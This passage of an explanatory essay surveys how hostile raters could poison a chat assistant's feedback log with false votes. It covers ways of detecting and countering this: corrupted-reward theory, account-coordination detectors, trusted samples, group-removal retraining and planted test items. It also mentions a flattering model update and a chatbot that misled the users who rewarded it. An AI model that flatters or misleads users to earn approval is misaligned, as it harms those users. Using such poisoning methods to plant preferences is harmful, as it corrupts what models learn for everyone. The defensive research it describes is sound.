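No experiment described here shows an outsider changing a commercial chatbot through votes. Hillel and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and assembled the log themselves from the attacker's examples and a public dataset. They also tried their prompts on GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, which gave the attacker's reply 43% of the time. That is close to the even split the attack needs, but they could not train GPT-5 on the resulting votes.

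Production systems may discard most of these votes before training. A platform can limit how many ratings it takes from each account, remove conversations that look contrived, or give votes a small weight relative to other rewards, as Meta did with its hearts. If it trains a reward model first, that model also has to learn the false preference. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

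Other features of deployed systems could help an attacker. Most users never vote, so a person who rates every reply has far more influence than an ordinary user. At the rate Meta reported for hearts, about one per thousand replies, 200 false votes would match all the votes ordinary users leave on 200,000 replies. Companies also retrain their models repeatedly. If an attack made the false reply slightly more common in one version, the attacker could more easily obtain that reply from the next version and approve it again. Hillel and colleagues did not test repeated rounds of attack and retraining.

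OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update suggests that user votes can change a deployed model, but those votes came from a large number of mostly sincere users. To judge whether a small hostile group could have the same effect, we would need to know how many honest ratings a company has on each narrow subject after filtering, and companies do not usually publish that number.

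## Telling hostile feedback from honest feedback in a log

A company that knows how many ratings it has on each subject still has to work out which are honest. It cannot do this from the log alone, because the log contains only the received reward, r'. Any clean reward r is perfectly consistent with the log if the added term is F = r' − r.

Suppose a platform stores only the average reward for each action: 1 for answering a vague question immediately, 0 for asking for clarification first, and 1 for answering the clarified question. At least three histories could have produced these averages.

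| What happened | Clean reward for "answer now" | Added reward | Logged reward | Best action on the clean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users like quick answers | 1 | 0 | 1 | Answer |
| An impatient designer added a bonus | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | Ask |
| A competitor added the same amount | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | Ask |

More records of the same kind would not help, because all three histories predict the same new records.

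*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) proves a general version of this limit. In its model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the learner observes. For any such world, the paper constructs a second one by replacing each true reward R with 1 − R and using a corruption function that turns 1 − R back into R before applying the original function. The learner observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so no learner can guarantee a worst-case loss below half that of the worst possible learner. This holds even for learners that can explore indefinitely, and offline learners have less information.

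Limiting the number of corrupt states does not guarantee that a learner can tell corrupt rewards from true ones. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments with at most two corrupt states. Even a learner given this limit and designed to maximize the true reward could settle permanently in a state with the lowest true reward, because its data did not show which states were corrupt.

A second source of information about the same reward helps. Suppose there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state gives false readings. If the learner can observe each state's reward only from that state, and reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If it can observe both rewards from each state, and reads 0 and 1 both times, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other answer would require both states to give false readings.

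Everitt and colleagues proved that a learner can recover the true reward of every state if it can observe each state either from a source known to be safe or from more than 2q sources, of which at most q are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward. They had faulty sensors in mind and assumed that every uncorrupted source reports the true reward exactly, which honest users do not. The owner of a feedback log can still use the theorem as a guide and look for either a few ratings known to be sound or many that do not share an origin. The owner can collect this evidence in stages, starting with whatever is easiest to get.

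### Removing the designer's term

The owner can first rule out the designer's own additions by recomputing the shaping term for every record, subtracting it from the recorded sum of raw feedback and shaping term, and comparing the result with the raw feedback. To allow this, the platform must store the raw feedback, the shaping term and their sum in separate columns, and keep the code and settings that produced the term.

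With a potential of 0.5 for a clear question, the shaping term is 0.45 for asking and −0.5 for the later answer. If the record for asking has raw feedback of 0 and a stored sum of 0.45, the term explains the whole difference. If a record of "answer now" has raw feedback of 1, a recomputed term of 0 and a stored sum of 1.4, then 0.4 is unexplained. It might come from an undocumented bonus, a software fault or an intruder, and the date of the change may help identify which.

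Some terms are harder to recompute. Kuaishou's watch-time score depends on the user's earlier videos and on the other videos in the same training batch, so the same viewing could score 1 in one batch and 0 in another. The platform would have to store those inputs too.

Once the owner has isolated the shaping term, they can compare its sums along different routes to see whether it could change the best policy. But the log's columns will match exactly even if the raw feedback contains many false ratings.

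### Recording where each rating came from

To examine the raw feedback, the owner needs a record of which account left each rating and when, which reply it rated, and which model version wrote that reply. For paid annotation, the record should also name the supplier.

Suppose approval of immediate answers rises from 60% to 70% of 1,000 ratings. If the rate has risen among most kinds of users, their tastes have probably changed, or the replies have improved. But the same total could come from 750 older accounts that still approve 60% of the time and 250 new accounts that approve every time. The owner needs the account records to distinguish these cases and to identify the new accounts as a group to investigate, though they might belong to people in a country where the product has just launched.

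These records also change how the owner should count sources. If a competitor runs 500 accounts and the owner treats each account as a source, a majority vote needs more than 1,000 accounts in all to be safe. If the owner can show that one person runs all 500, they count as one source, and the vote needs only three independent sources in all, in principle. Common control is much harder to show when an attacker buys old accounts from different people.

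### Finding accounts that act together

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, look for coordination by starting from the ratings, whereas the usual method starts from the accounts. For each product, they compare a batch of star ratings with the product's earlier ratings, ignoring who left them. They score the batch by measuring how far the distribution has moved and subtracting the movement expected from chance. They then give each account the total score of the batches it took part in. An honest account may land in a distorted batch by accident, but an account that an attacker reuses will keep appearing in distorted batches.

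Guo and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. For each of 2,000 products, they changed six ratings in one batch of 30 to five stars and assigned them to invented accounts. When each invented account appeared once, the scores separated invented accounts from real reviewers no better than chance. When each appeared 16 times, an invented account outranked a real one about 80% of the time. They acknowledge that the method therefore depends on attackers reusing accounts.

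The false ratings moved the score by an average of 0.076 stars, less than the 0.104 stars by which real ratings had already drifted from the earlier pattern without any intervention. A weak attack could even make the accounts look less suspicious. In a test on a subset of the products, changing three ratings per batch moved the distribution closer to the earlier pattern, and the invented accounts scored lower than identical accounts in the unaltered data.

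In the most realistic test, Guo and colleagues hid 1,500 invented accounts among about 1.68 million real ones. An investigator working down the ranking would have to inspect 5,144 accounts to find half of the invented ones, or about one in every seven inspected. Ranking accounts by number of ratings reduced this to 907 inspections, because each invented account had rated eight products and very few real ones had. This result reflects a weakness in the test as much as the merit of counting, since a careful attacker would not give each account such an unusual number of ratings.

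Other methods use an account's behavior over time. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026, *Beyond Content*) studied 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that runs influence campaigns. They recorded only the order of each user's actions, such as starting a thread, commenting or replying, and not what the user wrote. They used these sequences to estimate each user's policy, which is the probability of each action in each situation, and trained a classifier to recognize the policies of the 99 linked accounts.

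The best version of the behavioral approach scored 94.9% on a measure that combines missed trolls and false alarms, against 91.2% for a classifier that used the text. The gap was wider with only three actions per user, when the behavioral approach scored 91.4% and the text classifier 74.2%. Trolls tended to start threads and seldom replied. They were also about twice as likely as ordinary users to post again within a minute.

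The classifiers consistently missed three of the 99 accounts. These three mostly replied to other people, as ordinary users do. Schneider and colleagues suggest that they may have been cover accounts, or that Reddit had labeled them wrongly. The method also needs known trolls to train on, and an account that only leaves thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings provides less behavior to analyze than one that writes posts.

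Coordinated accounts may become harder to recognize. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one AI agent directs other agents, which switch roles while promoting a product. The attack made representative detectors less effective. It also harmed the quality of other recommendations less than earlier attacks did, which makes it less noticeable.

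Hostile accounts may also influence the standard the platform judges them by. Community Notes is a system on X in which volunteers write and rate notes that add context to misleading posts. Its filter discards raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the system's final decisions. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the system's public code on simulated ratings, with some raters who voted against every note they found helpful. The filter removed most of these raters while they were few. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they had shifted the final decisions so far that their votes matched, and the filter kept them. From that point, the system published no helpful notes.

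### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are hostile. A detector that catches 95% of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will catch 950 hostile accounts, but it will also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged accounts, or about 8.7%, are hostile.

If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 90% of the accounts flagged by both would be hostile. But the mistakes would probably be related, because an honest night-shift nurse who rates only medical answers may look odd by several measures at once. If the second detector also flags half of the honest accounts that the first flagged, only 15% of the accounts flagged by both are hostile.

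The same arithmetic applies to the Reddit result. About 0.8% of the accounts in that study were trolls. The best score is consistent with a classifier that catches 90% of the trolls and is correct for 90% of the accounts it flags. If only 0.1% of accounts were trolls and the error rates stayed the same, about half of the flagged accounts would be trolls. Schneider and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to an analyst instead of acting on them automatically.

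A detector that removes 1% of honest accounts does little harm if its mistakes are spread evenly, but more if they fall on the few people who rate a particular subject. If it removes most of the honest votes on vague questions, the competitor needs fewer false votes to outweigh those that remain.

### Experts, minorities and changing tastes

Honest feedback can also look like sabotage. Suppose an expert gives a thumbs-down to a fluent, well-liked answer because it contains a subtle mistake. The expert disagrees with the majority and seems wrong to a reader who cannot see the mistake.

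Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) show in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that language models often fail to recognize when a revision has fixed the problem a user objected to. They collected real conversations in which a user had objected to a reply, and asked a model to revise the reply with or without seeing the objection. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the objection and 70% when it didn't, and a small model in 53% and 26%. They then took the cases where only the revision made with the objection had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model which revision was better. It chose the corrected one in only 34% of cases for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's.

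The figures for real conversations are rough because they rely on another model's labels for whether each revision fixed the problem, and those labels matched a human check only weakly. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves, and agreement with the human check was good. In that experiment, the judge chose the corrected reply in 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one. A platform that uses a language model to discard ratings that look wrong may therefore discard some of its most useful ones, especially where users have information the model lacks.

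Honest users also want different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the objections, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest were closer to personal taste, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A thumbs-down on the original recipe is sincere, but a model trained on enough of these ratings would stop suggesting recipes with cheese to other users.

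Ordinary disagreement can have the same effect as an attack in a system that relies on agreement among raters. Truong and colleagues also ran simulations in which every rater was honest. When the raters differed widely in how readily they called a note helpful, the system left more than 80% of the helpful notes unpublished.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) describes a way to give less weight to unreliable raters. It reports a test on real ratings in which 1,000 of 172,780 raters became attackers. A third of them voted by political side, a third voted at random, and a third called every note helpful. The method gave the attacker a lower weight in 96% of comparisons between an attacker and an honest rater. But real people also vote by political side or approve of everything, so although a low weight is a good reason to rely less on someone's ratings, it is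 weak evidence that the person is hostile.

### Comparing the log with a trusted sample

Since unusual accounts are often honest, the owner also has to check whether their ratings are right. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) explain why this can require the owner's own judgment. Suppose 40% of raters are reliable and the others are working together. The dishonest group can copy the reliable raters' pattern of high and low ratings but shuffle which items receive them. Both groups are then equally consistent, so comparing raters with one another can't show which group to believe. The owner can find out by rating some of the items personally.

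Reliable raters roughly agree on the order of the items, so they form one large group. If they make up 40% of all raters, there can be at most two separate groups of that size, and the owner needs only enough ratings to tell which group is reliable. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the number of ratings needed does not grow with the number of raters or items. It depends mainly on how accurate the result has to be and how common good items are.

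Their proof assumes that the owner assigns items to raters at random, but in a log, users choose what to ask and whether to vote. An attacker can therefore vote mainly on prompts written for the attack, which no honest user has rated. To account for this, the owner should choose the trusted sample by subject. If one vote in a hundred concerns vague questions, a random sample of 200 replies will include about two replies to such questions. If all 200 trusted ratings instead concern vague questions and the true approval rate is 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a logged rate of 70% would be hard to attribute to chance.

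Users and trusted raters can give very different ratings even when everyone is honest. Trusted raters are often employees or paid experts, and may like flattery less than users do. In the earlier comparison of a candid and a flattering reply, sincere users gave the flattering one 0.9. If trusted raters gave it 0.5, honest ratings alone would produce a gap of 0.4.

The timing and source of the owner's trusted ratings can also matter. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes collecting feedback separately from the behavior that could influence it. For a chat assistant, this could mean asking someone who took no part in the conversation, since the assistant has had no chance to influence them.

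### Retraining without a group

A trusted sample can show that ratings are wrong, but not whether they changed what the assistant learned. To find out, the owner can retrain without the suspected group's ratings and compare the two policies. Suspicion grows if those ratings moved the policy toward something the group would gain from, such as recommending one seller's kettle.

The test should remove the whole group of accounts at once. Suppose honest users cast 70 votes for asking first and 30 for answering immediately, and a group of 60 accounts adds 60 votes for answering immediately. Answering immediately then wins 90 to 70. Removing any one account doesn't change the winner, so testing the accounts one at a time would clear all 60. Removing them together changes the result to 70 to 30 for asking first.

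In a related test on their Amazon data, Guo and colleagues deleted each invented account's own rating before computing its score. The accounts became slightly easier to tell from identical accounts in the unaltered data, as the success rate rose from 74% to 78%. This shows that the score reflected the group's shared effect and not just the account's own rating. But they removed one rating at a time and did not retrain anything, so the test does not show what would happen without the group.

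The owner also needs a comparison, because removing any 60 accounts changes the data. If the owner removes 60 of the 160 at random, the expected split is about 56 to 44 in favor of answering, so the policy stays the same. For a neural network, the owner should repeat both kinds of training with different random seeds, since two runs on the same data can also differ. This takes a lot of compute with a large model. Retraining only the reward model and checking which replies change rank takes less.

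Removing a group's chats to test its influence can mislead when the offline learner is cautious, because the log then has fewer records. In the earlier log with 100 immediate answers and 20 chats in which the assistant asked first, the learner subtracts 1/√n from each average and chooses to ask. Suppose 16 of those 20 chats came from one group of honest testers. With only the other four, asking is worth 0.9 × (1 − 1/√4) = 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 for answering, so the learner stops asking. It stops because the log has too few records of asking, but the change could wrongly suggest that the testers had pushed the assistant toward it. The owner can avoid this mistake by keeping the group's conversations and replacing only its ratings, for example with the average from other users.

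Even a clear result can have an innocent explanation, because honest minorities also benefit from the policies their ratings favor. Blind users who reject replies full of tables will move the assistant toward plain text. Removing their ratings would change the policy in a way that harms them, just as removing the competitor's accounts would harm the competitor. Unlike the competitor's ratings, the blind users' ratings describe how useful the replies were to them. To judge whether ratings do this, the owner has to look at what happens after the reply.

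### Testing outcomes that raters do not control

Some tasks have results that do not depend on anyone's rating, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a booking exists. After an answer to a vague question, the owner can check whether the user had to ask again. Before release, the owner can try the new policy on a small number of conversations and compare such results with those of the old policy, though this requires new data beyond the log.

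Ratings from the same users are a poor substitute for an independent check, as OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update showed. Truong and colleagues say that damage from raters who oppose every helpful note may be hard to detect unless someone independently checks the published notes. When the hostile raters in their simulations targeted only notes with one political leaning, the damage was easier to see, because the published share of those notes fell from about 20% to 1% while other notes were hardly affected. But the platform can detect this only if it knows each note's leaning, and the algorithm's own estimates of leaning were often inaccurate.

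An average can hide a targeted attack, as it did when Williams and colleagues' chatbot misled only the 2% of users who rewarded it. The owner therefore has to test the subject and the users that the suspected ratings concern. Attackers can also manipulate some outcomes. For example, if the platform counts return visits as success, the competitor's accounts can raise that count by coming back.

A bad outcome shows that the policy does harm, but not who caused it. If doubts remain, the owner can train a learner that tolerates some false ratings, or rely less on the highest scores. Everitt and colleagues analyzed a learner that picks at random among all high-scoring states. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, this learner loses at most about 0.06 of a maximum reward of 1, while one that always picks the highest-scoring state can lose nearly all of it.

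### Probing with known answers

A more direct test is possible when the reward function is still running. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) considers companies that train a model on a customer's reward function, which the customer might use to teach the model harmful behavior. The defense mixes a few responses known to be harmful with the model's own and sends them all to the reward function. If the harmful responses score at least as high on average as the model's own, the defense treats the function as hostile and reverses its rewards. It missed fewer than 10% of the hostile cases during training. The false alarm rate on harmless tasks was as high as 75% at first, because the untrained model's own responses mostly scored 0, but the false alarms did little damage and became rarer as the model improved. A customer who knew about the defense could raise the share of missed cases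 to about 30% by marking down responses that looked planted, but this also spoiled the harmful training.

A fixed log does not allow this test, because it contains ratings only for the replies that users saw at the time, and nobody can submit a new reply for rating. The log's owner can train a reward model on it and probe that model, but the model's scores reflect the log it was trained on. If it scores a flattering reply above a correct one, the cause may be false votes or the sincere preferences of many users.

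A platform can plant test items before it collects the next log. It might show some users a reply known to be correct and others a reply with a harmless mistake, and record which accounts approve of each. Old replies can also serve as test items if their quality is easy to check, as with sums, dates or code. This method tests the raters, not a reward function, and it works best on raters who are careless or indiscriminate. A competitor who targets only vague questions can rate every sum honestly, so some test items have to resemble the likely target. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that questions with known answers do not suit open-ended tasks, where several answers can be equally good.

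Planted items also need a lot of traffic. If users react to one reply in a thousand, as they did with Meta's hearts, the platform has to show an item 100,000 times to get about 100 reactions, and most accounts will never rate one. Paid annotators rate everything they receive, so a platform can test each of them with a few dozen items.

The table lists what the owner would usually find with each of these checks, but a careful attacker can imitate some of the innocent patterns.

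| Check | Designer shaping | Honest error or taste | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the shaping term and subtract it | Nothing is left over | Nothing is left over | Nothing, or small errors in both directions | Errors in one direction if someone edited the stored sums; nothing if the votes are false |
| See where the change occurs | In every record the formula covers, from a known date | Across many unrelated accounts | Scattered | In linked accounts or one supplier's work, often on one subject |
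| Compare with trusted ratings | Raw feedback agrees | A gap wherever users and trusted raters want different things | Agreement on average | A gap on the targeted subject |
| Retrain without a suspected group | Little change | Little change, unless the group is a minority with its own needs | Little change | The policy moves away from what the group gains from |
| Test independent outcomes | Better or worse, depending on the term | Often worse although ratings improve | About the same or slightly worse | Worse where the group gains |
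| Correct the problem and wait | It stops | It stops, unless the model finds another way to earn the reward | It continues at the same rate | It returns through other accounts or other actions |
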